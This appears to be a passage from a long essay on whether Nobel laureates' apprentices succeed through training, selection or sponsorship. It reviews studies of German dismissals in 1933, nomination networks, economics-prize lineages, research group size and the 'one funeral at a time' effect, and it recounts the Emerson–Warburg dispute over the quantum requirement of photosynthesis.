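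The early-career and late-career advisers also came from different generations, which complicates the comparison. The late-career advisers had all stayed in academia for at least twenty years, while the early-career group included people who would later leave. Hong and colleagues plan to add doctorates from before 2006 so that they can compare the same advisers at different stages of their careers. For now, their results and those of Malmgren and colleagues suggest that a student has no general reason to prefer the most established master. The results do not show whether young masters teach better or attract better students.

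### When professors leave

Waldinger used the Nazi dismissal of professors to separate the effect of training from that of selection. In April 1933, the government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934, it had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. They were younger on average than the colleagues who stayed, but they accounted for 47 per cent of the professors' published work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors, while Hamburg lost none.

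Waldinger studied 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other scientists had cited work that its professors published before the dismissals, so a department's score changed only when people joined or left. He compared changes in students' results at departments where the dismissals had altered quality with changes elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effects of permanent advantages, such as Göttingen's reputation, and of anything that affected all German students alike. Some departments' scores rose because the professors they lost had been cited less than the ones who stayed.

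A department's quality made a large difference to its students. One standard deviation is a measure of how much departments typically differed.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
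| Ever cited in a mathematics journal | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little over half of the average. Selection is a much weaker explanation here than in the other studies, because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by how able their students were. Even the students who finished in 1938 had entered university in 1930 on average, before they could have foreseen the dismissals. But changing university was common, so the ablest students could still have left damaged departments, which would exaggerate the effect. Jewish students were also persecuted themselves, but Waldinger's results did not change when he left them out.

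Waldinger's estimates measure the effect of a whole department, including its lectures and the professors who did not supervise the student. Times Higher Education reported that the dismissals did most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited, so the individual master probably mattered a good deal. But a student whose supervisor fled abroad lost a sponsor as well as a teacher. The design removes much of the effect of selection, but it cannot separate training from sponsorship. Training probably matters more for getting a dissertation into a top journal, and sponsorship for getting a chair.

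A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to examine science professors who kept their posts. The quality of their local colleagues made no difference to their productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did. If good departments had helped people mainly through better equipment, the professors should have suffered too. The students seem to have gained something that established scientists no longer needed, such as training or a way into the profession.

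Kikuchi and Nakajima came closer to measuring the effect of an individual master. They studied a leading physics programme in Japan, where students usually stay on with a new adviser if their own retires, moves away or dies. They compared each student's publications from the master's degree with those from the doctorate, so that they could measure progress separately from any ability that stayed the same throughout.

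Kikuchi and Nakajima then looked at how much students' progress varied between groups that had started under the same adviser in different years. Replacing an adviser should make progress more variable only if advisers differ in quality, because some groups will then get a better adviser and others a worse one. Progress did vary more among students who had changed advisers, and from the extra variation they calculated a lower limit for how much advisers differ. An adviser one standard deviation better than average added about 0.64 first-authored papers in top journals during a student's doctorate.

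Students might have avoided advisers they knew were about to retire, so Kikuchi and Nakajima repeated the analysis using only advisers who had moved or died. They still found a strong effect. They also found it when they gave students no credit for papers written with an adviser, which makes it unlikely that good advisers were just adding students' names to their own work. Changing advisers did not help or harm students on average, so the disruption itself does not explain the result. This makes it a little less likely that Waldinger measured only the shock of losing a supervisor, although losing one to retirement is hardly comparable to what happened in 1933.

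These two studies are good evidence that teachers affect what their students achieve. But they measure papers, citations and posts, and Nobel Prizes are too rare to study with the same methods. If one apprentice in 1,000 normally won a prize and a great master doubled the chance, researchers would need about 23,500 apprentices with great masters and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Waldinger studied 690 students in all. Anyone arguing that training produces laureates must therefore extrapolate from its effect on more ordinary success.

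The Japanese study also leaves open whether eminent scientists are the best teachers, because Kikuchi and Nakajima define a good adviser as one whose students make more progress, whatever the adviser's reputation. Their finding that advisers differ widely would hold even if the best advisers had never won a Nobel Prize, as Sommerfeld never did.

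## Sponsorship, resources and cumulative advantage

A good adviser improves what students achieve, but a laureate's apprentice may also leave the laboratory with papers in leading journals, an introduction to the head of a strong department, and a master who can nominate him for a Nobel Prize. If this sponsorship, rather than training, decided who wins, laureates' apprentices would win more often than equally able scientists even if the apprentices had learned nothing about good work.

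### The Matthew effect

Merton named the Matthew effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says whoever has will receive more. In his 1968 article, he described how scientists give too much credit to the more famous researcher when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. He also retold a story about Lord Rayleigh, whose name had once come off a paper he submitted to the British Association. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

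In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested how an author's reputation affects peer review, using an economics paper by the laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior colleague. All the reviewers read the same paper. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only Inoua's.

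A laureate's name on a paper can therefore do much to help an apprentice publish it. But it can also hurt him, because readers may give the master the credit for joint work. This may be another reason why Ma and colleagues found that apprentices did best when they published little with their masters. Independent apprentices may have had better taste, or they may just have received more of the credit they deserved.

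A small early advantage can grow into a large one. Suppose two equally able scientists compete for 20 grants, awarded one at a time, and each scientist's chance of getting the next grant is proportional to one plus the number he already has. Before they start, a laureate's recommendation wins one of them an extra grant. He now has a two in three chance of getting the first of the 20, and on average he will get 13 of them. He has a 71 per cent chance of getting more of the 20 than his rival and a 24 per cent chance of getting fewer. If past grants made no difference, each would expect to get ten, and the recommendation would add only the one grant it brought. Real committees can partly judge ability, which should weaken the effect, but the advantage can also compound over decades.

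### Who nominates the winners

Past laureates in chemistry or physics can nominate candidates for the chemistry prize every year, but most professors outside the Nordic countries can do so only if the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences selects them or their university. *How the Nobel Committee for Chemistry Has Shaped the Nobel Prize* (Seeman, Amaya and Restrepo, 2025) lists the eligible nominators, who also include members of the Academy and chemistry professors at Nordic universities. The committee invites nominations each autumn for the following year's prize, assesses those it receives by 31 January and makes a recommendation. The Academy then chooses the winners by majority vote in October.

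In *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection*, Gallotti and De Domenico (2019) analysed about 17,000 nominations from 1901 to 1965 (nominations stay secret for at least 50 years), for the literature and peace prizes as well as the sciences. Candidates nominated by a past laureate in their first year of nomination were, on average, 250 per cent more likely to win than other candidates. They tended to have more nominations, but they still had an advantage over candidates with the same number. A candidate without a laureate's support needed 2.75 times as many nominations in the first year to have the same chance.

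Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that the committees gave more weight to laureates' opinions. This is plausible, but laureates may also have been better at recognising prizeworthy work. A committee that ignored who made each nomination would still choose laureates' candidates more often if those candidates were better.

They also found 363 laureates in the largest connected part of the nomination network, compared with about 315 when they reassigned the prizes at random. I think this is weaker evidence of favouritism, because winning a prize makes someone a nominator. Laureates would therefore have more connections than other people even if the committees had been fair.

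Gallotti and De Domenico counted support from any laureate, whether or not he had trained the candidate, and this is the main gap for the argument about apprenticeship. Matching the nominations to academic genealogies would show how often masters nominated their own apprentices and whether those nominations were unusually successful.

Ko, Jang and Yang (2024), in *Universalism and particularism in the recommendations of the nobel prize for science*, found that scientists nominated their compatriots more often than chance would predict, especially in developed countries. Pairs of countries also tended to nominate each other's scientists. Some of this may be innocent, since scientists know the work done near them best. But a scientist's chances still depended partly on where the nominators were. Gallotti and De Domenico found that German nominators were largely absent between 1936 and 1948,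 while the number of American nominators grew. An apprentice in postwar America therefore had many more potential sponsors than one in Germany, regardless of what either had learned.

Gallotti and De Domenico also simulated how long such an advantage could last. They gave men and women the same range of merit but made all the first nominators men, and had nominators favour people like themselves. Men won most of the early prizes. Their lead shrank over time, but more slowly when each new laureate automatically became a nominator, as in the real system. The same should happen with academic families if laureates favour their academic relatives, so a lineage could go on winning prizes for some time without being any better than its rivals.

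### Economists with laureate relatives

Nominations for the economics prize are still secret, so nobody can check directly whether laureates nominate their former students. In *Nobel begets Nobel*, Tol (2023) instead asked whether economists who were already plausible candidates were more likely to win if they were academically close to earlier winners.

There is no official list of candidates, so Tol made one. He started with the Citation Laureates, highly cited researchers whom the company Clarivate names as possible future winners. He added four economists from a database of highly cited papers and authors, then others on his own judgement, such as Joan Robinson and Frank Knight, who died too early to appear on recent lists. Each person counted as a candidate in every year from 1970 in which they were alive, over 40 and had not yet won. This gave him 4,899 observations, one per candidate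 per year. Removing the names he added hardly changed the results.

To measure closeness, Tol gave a candidate one point for each professor who had already won, half a point for each professor's professor who had, a third for each winner one generation further back, and so on. A candidate with one laureate professor and one laureate three generations back would have 1⅓ points. He divided the total by the number of laureates at the time, then rescaled the scores so that the closest candidate each year scored one. He measured closeness to laureate students the same way, but counted down the generations. He measured closeness between fellow students by how many professors they had in common.

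A professor's prize counts toward a student's score only if the professor won before the student did. Esther Duflo's three professors all became laureates, but none before she did in 2019, so they added nothing to her score.

Candidates were more likely to win if their students or fellow students had already won, but less likely if their professors had. In Tol's model, candidates without laureate students or fellow students had at most a 20 per cent chance in a given year, while those most closely connected to laureates in both ways had a chance of over 80 per cent. The higher figure is an extreme case, since the average candidate's chance was only about 2 per cent.

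The negative effect of a laureate professor appears only when the model also includes fellow students. The two measures overlap, because a laureate who has trained one winner has often trained several. When Tol left out fellow students, the effect became positive but insignificant, so it could easily be due to chance. Having a laureate professor is hardly a handicap in general, since Tol also lists 27 economists who won after one of their professors had.

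More importantly, Tol compared only people whose work was already good enough for a prize. If a master's training helps an apprentice do such work, most of its effect comes before the comparison starts. In the following invented case, laureates and other professors each train 1,000 equally able students:

| | Trained by a laureate | Trained by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
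| Those who do prizeworthy work | 20 | 5 |
| Those who win | 6 | 2 |
| Chance of winning among prizeworthy candidates | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of winning among all students | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The laureates' students were three times as likely to win, because four times as many of them became candidates. Someone who studied only the 25 prizeworthy candidates would nonetheless conclude that a laureate professor lowers the chance of winning. A real study would still have to show that the students had been equally able at the start, but even if they had been, Tol could not have detected the benefit. He acknowledges that his study does not address how economists become worthy of the prize.

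The way people become candidates could by itself make laureates' students less likely to win than other candidates. If these students attract more citations for work of the same quality, some will become candidates with slightly weaker work than others needed, and the committee may notice the difference.

Tol found no sign that having a laureate as a professor improved a candidate's chances of winning. This counts against the idea that laureates often secure prizes for their former students by nominating them. Tol compared only prizeworthy candidates, but this does not hide the effect of nominations, because they come after the prizeworthy work.

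Help seems more likely to have come from students and fellow students. Only fellow students who had won within the past ten years made a difference, which would fit if new laureates are especially keen to nominate their friends. Tol also checked whether a prize brings a winner's fellow students more readers. Their citations rose significantly in six cases, fell in 12 and did not change significantly in 14, so wider readership is unlikely to be the explanation. He concludes that lobbying is possible. But fellow students often work on related problems in the same years, so their discoveries may become ready for a prize around the same time.

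(Tol also tried to compare living professors, who can nominate, with dead ones. His table gives exactly the same figures for this comparison as for the one between recent and earlier winners, so one set is probably a copying error.)

### The larger study of 2026

In *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, Tol and Peter Dolton returned to the question with 374 laureates and candidates. They added citation records, co-authors, colleagues, journal editorships and family ties, and even had an AI rate the candidates' attractiveness from photographs, which made no difference. They also allowed for the committee's habit of rotating the prize among the fields of economics. Only one of the three earlier results held up well:

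| Relative who had already won | Tol | Dolton and Tol, 14 versions of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Better chance | Better chance in 13, no clear effect in one |
| Fellow student of the same professor | Better chance | No clear effect in 12, better in one, worse in one |
| Professor | Worse chance | No clear effect in 12, better in two |

The negative professor effect disappeared, so it is even less reasonable to conclude that training under a laureate does harm. But no positive effect replaced it, so there is still little sign that professors secure prizes for their former students.

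The effect of having a laureate student could come from students sponsoring their masters, with grateful students nominating them for the prize. It could also be fair recognition, because a student's prize draws attention to the master's earlier work that made it possible. Co-authoring a paper with a laureate, particularly an older one, also helped. Dolton and Tol suggest that this could reflect mentoring, favouritism or good economists choosing to work together, but they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

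A candidate's chances also depended heavily on whether it was his field's turn, which had nothing to do with whom he knew or what he had learned. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are 196 possible moves between 14 fields and only 57 actual moves from one year's prize to the next. Dolton and Tol also used the same 57 moves both to estimate the rotation and to help explain who won, which makes the rotation look more predictable than it would have been at the time.

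The chance of winning peaked at age 71 or 72. By then, an economist who finished a doctorate at 28 would have spent more than forty years competing for posts, funds and honours. If a master's sponsorship matters, it probably matters most early in those years, when it could help someone become a candidate. Neither study can detect that kind of help, for the same reason they can't detect the benefits of training.

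### Large groups and small ones

Research on ordinary scientists is more informative about the early years. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* points out that many studies of mentoring included only people who stayed in academia. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, tried to avoid this by including those who left. They combined the Academic Tree with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They measured group size by counting the people the same mentor trained within five years before or after an apprentice's graduation, then compared apprentices from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest. They counted apprentices as having "survived" if they had trained at least one person within 25 years.

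A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that apprentices' academic survival rate in the 1990s was 30 to 40 per cent lower in large groups than in small ones. But the survivors from large groups trained more people and received more citations each year. In chemistry and physics, they were also 16 to 18 per cent more common among the most cited 5 per cent than group size alone would predict, although this advantage had roughly halved since earlier decades. Roberta Sinatra, who co-wrote the study, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that apprentices in large groups may leave because they have to compete for the mentor's time.

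Some details fit this explanation. Mentors who published more had apprentices who were less likely to survive. In large groups, the survivors had written more papers with the mentor than those who left, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Busy mentors may have to choose whom to help, and those they choose do well. But mentors might choose the apprentices who already look most promising, in which case a mentor's attention is partly a sign of the apprentice's ability.

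Large groups could also have better survivors simply because more of their weaker apprentices leave. Imagine ten apprentices from small groups and ten from large groups, with abilities from 1 to 10 in each set. If the weakest four leave the small groups and the weakest six leave the large ones, the survivors' average ability is 7.5 for small groups and 8.5 for large groups, although nobody has improved. As this explanation would predict, when Xing and colleagues included the apprentices who left, those from small groups received more citations on average. But when they compared apprentices with similar early publication records, survivors from large groups still did better on most measures. This suggests that weeding out is not the whole explanation, although early publications are a rough guide to ability.

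"Survival" is also a narrow measure. A chemist who left a large laboratory for a good job in industry counts as a dropout, and so does someone who kept publishing but never trained anyone.

Laureates tend to have many students, so these findings probably apply to many of their laboratories. A large laboratory with a high dropout rate and a few outstanding survivors would produce the kind of successful apprentice Zuckerman interviewed.

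### Resources during and after training

A master's resources can make an apprentice look more accomplished than they are. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 mentor-apprentice pairs in the biosciences. They counted papers in the 6,847 journals that scored highly on three citation measures, and compared what predicted such papers during training with what predicted them afterwards.

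Apprentices who published in top journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor and had slightly more fellow apprentices. Both associations reversed after training. For every extra 10 percentage points of papers written with the mentor, apprentices who still published in top journals did so 4 per cent less often over the next five years and 2.3 per cent less often over 20 years. Their chance of publishing there at all differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

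About three quarters of the apprentices published in a top journal during training. More than a third of those did not publish in top journals more often afterwards, and some stopped altogether. Just over half of the apprentices who had not published in one during training did so later. An early paper in a top journal is therefore a useful sign of later success but far from a guarantee, and some of the credit for it may belong to the laboratory rather than the apprentice.

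The advantage associated with a mentor's contacts lasted longer. Zeng and colleagues measured what share of the people who had written papers with both mentor and apprentice kept working with the apprentice in the first three years after training. For every extra tenth of these collaborators they kept, apprentices published 5.4 per cent more papers in top journals in years four to ten, and 2.7 per cent more in years six to twenty. A master can provide a network of collaborators without teaching anything. But able scientists also find it easier to keep their collaborators, and Zeng and colleagues stress that their results do not show cause and effect.

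A master can also withhold resources. *Exaptation* (2024), a study of how apprentices become independent, notes that some mentors do not let apprentices take projects with them when they leave, though doing so is often crucial to a junior scientist's success. Two apprentices could learn the same standards from the same master and have very different careers because only one kept his project.

### Help that requires no teaching

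A laureate could help an apprentice without passing on any standards, by providing nominations, recommendations, a famous co-author's name, money, a project to take away or a list of collaborators. He could do all of this for someone he had hardly spoken to. The evidence is clearest for the famous co-author's name, because the experiment with Smith's and Inoua's names changed the name on the paper while its quality stayed the same.

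Attention differs from sponsorship and resources because a master who spends hours criticising an apprentice's drafts and experiments can hardly avoid showing him what good work looks like. If apprentices in large groups fail for lack of attention, as Xing and colleagues suspect, that supports the training explanation more than its rival. But they measured attention by counting joint papers, which bring an apprentice the master's name as well as his criticism, so the data cannot show which of the two helped.

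Sponsorship also seems to explain who gets the chance to do important work, and who gets credit for it, better than it explains how they do it. A recommendation can get young scientists a laboratory and a well-known name can get their papers past reviewers, but they must still choose a problem and recognise a sound result. A fairer test of training would therefore compare laureates' apprentices with other scientists who had similar funds and equipment, using reviewers who did not know whose work they were reading. If the apprentices still did better, sponsorship could not easily explain the difference, though selection still might.

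## Independence, several mentors and inherited error

The argument's last premise is that apprentices inherit sound standards. But a master who trains students well, chooses able ones and helps their careers can still teach them something false. The question is whether an apprentice can keep what is good in the training and drop the rest.

An apprentice may take over a master's topics and beliefs as well as techniques and standards of work. A topic is something to work on, such as photosynthesis, while a belief is a conclusion about the world, such as that a plant needs four units of light to release one molecule of oxygen. A student can apply an inherited standard to the master's readings as much as to anyone's, but an inherited belief gives the student a reason to stop checking. Inheriting a topic does no harm by itself, although Ma and colleagues found that apprentices did best on topics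 unlike their master's.

### What Emerson took from Warburg

The American plant physiologist Robert Emerson learned to measure photosynthesis in Otto Warburg's laboratory in Berlin, then used Warburg's methods to dispute Warburg's best-known figure for it. Rabinowitch (1961), a chemist who later worked with Emerson for twelve years, says in the memoir *Robert Emerson* that Emerson arrived in Berlin almost by accident. He had gone to Munich to study under Richard Willstätter, but Willstätter was in conflict with the university over anti-Semitism among its students and staff, and someone there advised Emerson to try Warburg instead.

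Emerson said he had learned from Warburg "the techniques which I have continued to use". Krebs credited Warburg with teaching him self-criticism, but Rabinowitch traces Emerson's standards mainly to a strict New England upbringing, which his time in Germany reinforced. Emerson used to say that to understand him, you had to have known his father. If an experiment was not precise enough for him, he called it "n.g.", for no good, and ignored it. Emerson kept a technique and a topic but gave up a belief, and the standards that led him to give it up may not have come from Warburg.

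The belief was about how efficient photosynthesis is. Light comes in packets called quanta, and in 1922 and 1923 Warburg and Erwin Negelein measured how many quanta the green alga *Chlorella* must absorb to release one molecule of oxygen. They found about four. Hill and Govindjee (2014), in *The controversy over the minimum quantum requirement for oxygen evolution*, explain why this looked right. To make carbohydrate, a plant has to move four hydrogen atoms from water to each molecule of carbon dioxide, which suggested one quantum per atom. Four quanta of red light per molecule also supply enough energy, since they provide 172 kilocalories per mole and the reaction needs at least 112. Photosynthesis would then be about 65 per cent efficient.

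Most scientists accepted the figure for about fifteen years, partly because of Warburg's authority as an experimenter. William Arnold, a former student of Emerson's, obtained the first contrary result. He measured the heat that algae give off and reported at least nine quanta in his 1935 thesis, but did not publish the result until 1949. Govindjee (1999), in *On the requirement of minimum number of four versus eight quanta*, speculates that Emerson did not encourage Arnold to publish because he could not yet believe that Warburg, his own professor, was wrong.

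Then a group at the University of Wisconsin failed to reproduce Warburg's figure, and Emerson took leave from Caltech to investigate with the physicist Charlton Lewis. They used Warburg's technique of manometry, sealing algae in a vessel and measuring changes in gas pressure. Photosynthesis releases oxygen and uses up carbon dioxide, so one pressure reading depends on two unknown amounts. Warburg had assumed that the algae took up one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they released. He and Negelein had tested this in bright light for more than an hour, but they had measured efficiency in dim light over five minutes.

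When Emerson and Lewis largely followed Warburg's procedure, they got no more than three quanta, which was even lower than his own figure. But they saw a sudden peak when the light came on, and they suspected that most of it was carbon dioxide escaping from the cells. To find out, they put equal amounts of algae in two vessels with different proportions of gas to liquid. Carbon dioxide dissolves in water much more readily than oxygen, so the same release of gas changes the pressure differently in each vessel. If the algae release x of oxygen and y of carbon dioxide (y is negative when they take it up), the two pressure changes are

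p₁ = a₁x + b₁y and p₂ = a₂x + b₂y

where the a's and b's depend on the vessels and on how well each gas dissolves. Two readings are then enough to find x and y separately. Rabinowitch credits Warburg with originating this method too, although Emerson and Lewis were the first to use it on photosynthesis.

The oxygen was fairly steady, while the carbon dioxide varied a great deal in the first ten minutes of light or darkness. Warburg and Negelein had taken their readings in the first five. For example, suppose algae absorb 80 quanta and release 10 molecules of oxygen, while the burst of carbon dioxide raises the pressure as much as another 10 molecules of oxygen would. The algae really need 8 quanta per molecule of oxygen, but anyone who counts the whole rise as oxygen will get 4. Emerson and Lewis calculated about 10 quanta per molecule from the oxygen alone.

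Emerson's training probably helped him find the fault, because he knew the method well enough to recognize its assumptions. According to Govindjee and Govindjee's *Personal Reminiscences of Robert Emerson and Eugene Rabinowitch*, Emerson made manometry much more precise than his professor had.

### How the dispute ended

By 1948 Warburg had answered with new measurements of four to five quanta, this time using two vessels, so Emerson's original objection no longer applied. Emerson invited him to the University of Illinois so they could compare their methods side by side. Warburg came that June. He had the laboratories left unheated in winter and the algae grown to his recipe, but was disappointed that there was no north-facing window to grow them in. In December he finally let outsiders watch his experiments. The results were inconsistent, and he blamed the algae. The two men signed a statement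 acknowledging that each had obtained his data under his own conditions, but they could not agree on what the data meant. Rabinowitch, who had suggested the visit and came to regret it, says that Warburg left without saying goodbye.

Warburg then worked with the American biochemist Dean Burk. In a slightly acid solution they again found four quanta or fewer. In an alkaline carbonate solution they got between 9.8 and 11.3, close to Emerson's results. Warburg dismissed such results as "unphysiological", meaning that algae could not work at their best in that solution. This rule about which evidence to accept was a standard of work, but it also protected his belief. An apprentice who inherited the rule would have had great trouble finding the mistake.

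A recipe can have a similar effect. Foster Rieke, at Johns Hopkins University, found about five quanta in 1939 using an acid solution made to Burk's recipe. His one experiment in carbonate gave about eight, and in further work published in 1949 he found nine to twelve.

In 1955 Emerson and Ruth Chalmers copied Warburg and Burk's set-up but used more precise manometers. They found the burst of carbon dioxide under Warburg's own conditions, and could not get the requirement below about eight. This persuaded most researchers. The main measurements up to then, as Hill and Govindjee report them, were:

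| Researchers | Year published | What they measured | Quanta per molecule of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warburg and Negelein | 1922–23 | Pressure, one vessel | 4–5 |
| Wisconsin group | 1938 | Gases, by chemical analysis | 16–20 |
| Wisconsin group | 1939 | Heat | 12, often about 10 |
| Emerson and Lewis | 1941 | Pressure, two vessels | About 10 |
| Arnold | 1949 | Heat | 9 or more |
| Warburg, Burk and others | 1949 | Pressure, acid solution | 3–4 |
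| Warburg, Burk and others | 1949 | Pressure, carbonate solution | 9.8–11.3 |
| Emerson and Chalmers | 1955 | Pressure, Warburg and Burk's set-up | About 8 at the lowest |

The theory followed within a few years, and Warburg contributed to it by accident. He had claimed that a little blue or green light made photosynthesis more efficient. While checking this, Emerson discovered that algae use far-red light poorly by itself but much better when they also receive red light of a shorter wavelength. He concluded that two pigment systems must be at work. By about 1960 the standard model had two light reactions, one after the other. Warburg had been right that one quantum drives one step, but each of the four electrons that come from water needs one quantum in each reaction, so the minimum is eight quanta rather than the four he had assumed.

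Emerson himself wrongly thought that a pigment called chlorophyll b drove one of the two systems. Govindjee, then a young scientist at Illinois, used to walk home with him and ask why he rejected the evidence against this. Emerson always replied that only his experiments could determine the answer. But his lamp did not emit the wavelengths that would have revealed the right pigment, a form of chlorophyll a. Using one that did, Govindjee and Rabinowitch found the pigment in 1960, the year after Emerson died in a plane crash. Emerson's high standard of evidence had helped him correct Warburg, but here it made him trust his own equipment too much.

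Both main accounts of the dispute come from Emerson's side and may be unfair about Warburg's conduct as a guest. The measurements are more reliable evidence, because some were made by people who had trained with neither man.

### Learning from a second mentor

Emerson needed other laboratories to raise doubts about Warburg's figure. An apprentice with two mentors might have such doubts sooner, because he has to decide for himself when they disagree.

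Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, looked for signs that scientists gain from combining the ideas of a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They took 18,856 sets of one apprentice, one doctoral mentor and one postdoctoral mentor from the Academic Tree, all in the life sciences and mostly in neuroscience. The sets covered 12,853 apprentices, since some had more than one doctoral or postdoctoral mentor. The researchers counted as successful any apprentice who went on to train somebody, and about 40 per cent did.

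Liénard and colleagues measured how similar two scientists' work was by comparing the words in their abstracts. They gave more weight to words that appeared in few other abstracts and reduced each abstract to 400 numbers. They then averaged these numbers for each scientist and calculated how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. They excluded papers the pair had written together.

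Successful apprentices had done work closer to that of each mentor, while their two mentors' work was less alike. Liénard and colleagues interpret this pattern as "intellectual synthesis". An example would be someone who learned to record from neurons in one laboratory and to alter genes in another, and then did both. Liénard and colleagues based this interpretation on several separate comparisons, and did not check whether any particular paper combined two mentors' ideas.

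The pattern also predicted success less well than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers combined all the measures in one statistical model, similarity to the doctoral mentor added nothing, so they dropped it. Having mentors who were dissimilar to each other still helped, as did being similar to the postdoctoral mentor. Together, these two measures improved the model about a sixth as much as the mentors' records of training scientists did. For every extra person a postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, an apprentice's odds of staying in research were 8.9 per cent higher. The final model used only 2,109 of the 18,856 sets, because some records were incomplete and apprentices needed time to train others.

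The choice of texts is also a problem. Liénard and colleagues excluded the papers an apprentice wrote with the doctoral mentor, and most of the remaining papers were written with the postdoctoral mentor. Those papers may reflect the postdoctoral mentor's ideas more than the apprentice's. The researchers also acknowledge that dissimilar mentors bring a wider range of contacts, so part of the benefit could come from sponsorship.

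Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, used a larger but simpler set of records, covering 95,502 people who took doctorates in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry after 1945 and before 2000. With each additional supervisor a person had, the odds of never supervising a student fell by 27.5 per cent. Among those who did become supervisors, the expected number of students rose by about 29 per cent. But this may be because able students attract more supervisors. Wuestman and colleagues think this effect is small because they allowed for how many students the supervisors had trained, but that number is weak evidence of the student's own ability.

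For the 9,296 people with two supervisors, Wuestman and colleagues also measured how distantly the supervisors were related in the academic family tree. If d is the number of steps from one supervisor to the other through their nearest common ancestor, the score is 1 − 1/d. The score is 0 if one had supervised the other, 0.5 if they had the same supervisor, and 1 if they had no known connection. Moving from 0 to 1 raised a person's expected number of students by 7.4 per cent but also raised the odds of having none by 13.5 per cent, though the second estimate is only just distinguishable from no effect. They describe dissimilar supervisors as a high-risk, high-gain choice, because attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail but sometimes produce something new.

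The gain in students barely makes up for the greater risk of never supervising anyone. If half of all students would otherwise never supervise, then with unrelated supervisors the share who do falls from 50 to about 46.8 per cent, and each of them has 7.4 per cent more students. The average per person rises by less than 1 per cent. Distance in an academic family tree is also a poor guide to how differently two people think, and a similar measure tried by Liénard and colleagues did not help to predict who succeeded.

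These studies do not show whether a second mentor protects anyone from error. Both measured success by the number of people a scientist trained, and a school that taught the same mistake to hundreds of students would score very well. They suggest that an apprentice can usually learn from more than one master without hurting his career, which makes it easier to recommend a second mentor for other reasons.

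### When an eminent scientist dies

If nobody within a lineage questions its beliefs, outsiders must, but an eminent master may deter them. The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

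For each scientist, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers from the last five years of life that listed him or her as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. An algorithm then found related papers by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each original paper and its related papers formed a subfield, typically with about 60 papers by the time of the death. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on the original paper's journal, year, citations and number of authors, and on the scientist's age. They excluded the eminent scientists' own papers, so a subfield could not shrink simply because a scientist's own papers stopped appearing.

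After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise was about 38 per cent for papers that eventually reached the most cited 1 per cent, and the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the new work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on different literature. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14 per cent, while papers that did cite it did not increase.

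The eminent scientists had rarely been able to block anyone directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, the rise in outsiders' papers was about 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited half of the scientists, and too small to distinguish from zero in the rest. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter where the dead scientist's co-authors sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, but these differences are uncertain.

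None of this shows that the dead scientists had been wrong. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the newcomers did not necessarily contradict earlier findings, and that their papers mostly added to existing work without displacing it. The scientists' presence had limited the range of approaches, which differs from inherited error but would make such an error harder to discover. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost some of what these subfields gained. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, which does not fit the idea that older scientists were blocking newcomers. Many co-authors had never been the scientist's apprentices, so the study is only indirect evidence about lineages.

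In an earlier version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the more cautious published article, they decline to draw policy conclusions and suggest that gatekeeping may even help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods allow people to build on one another's work.

### When experiment can show the master wrong

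Warburg outlived Emerson by eleven years, but his figure did not gain acceptance. In 1963 Rabinowitch overheard him say that the problem was now solved, perhaps because his main opponent was dead. Warburg had also said that Emerson neglected certain conditions, including young algae and 10 per cent carbon dioxide. Rajni Govindjee, Rabinowitch and Govindjee repeated the measurement under those conditions in 1968 and found eight to ten quanta.

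The following year, in his last paper on the subject, Warburg himself measured 12 quanta at the lowest light he used. He then argued that only the light absorbed by a particular compound of chlorophyll and carbonic acid should count, and recalculated the figure as about three. Govindjee notes that nobody else has found evidence for this compound. Warburg believed that photosynthesis must be nearly perfect. Nickelsen (2007) writes in *Otto Warburg's first approach to photosynthesis* that he never completely abandoned a model of the process he had proposed around 1920.

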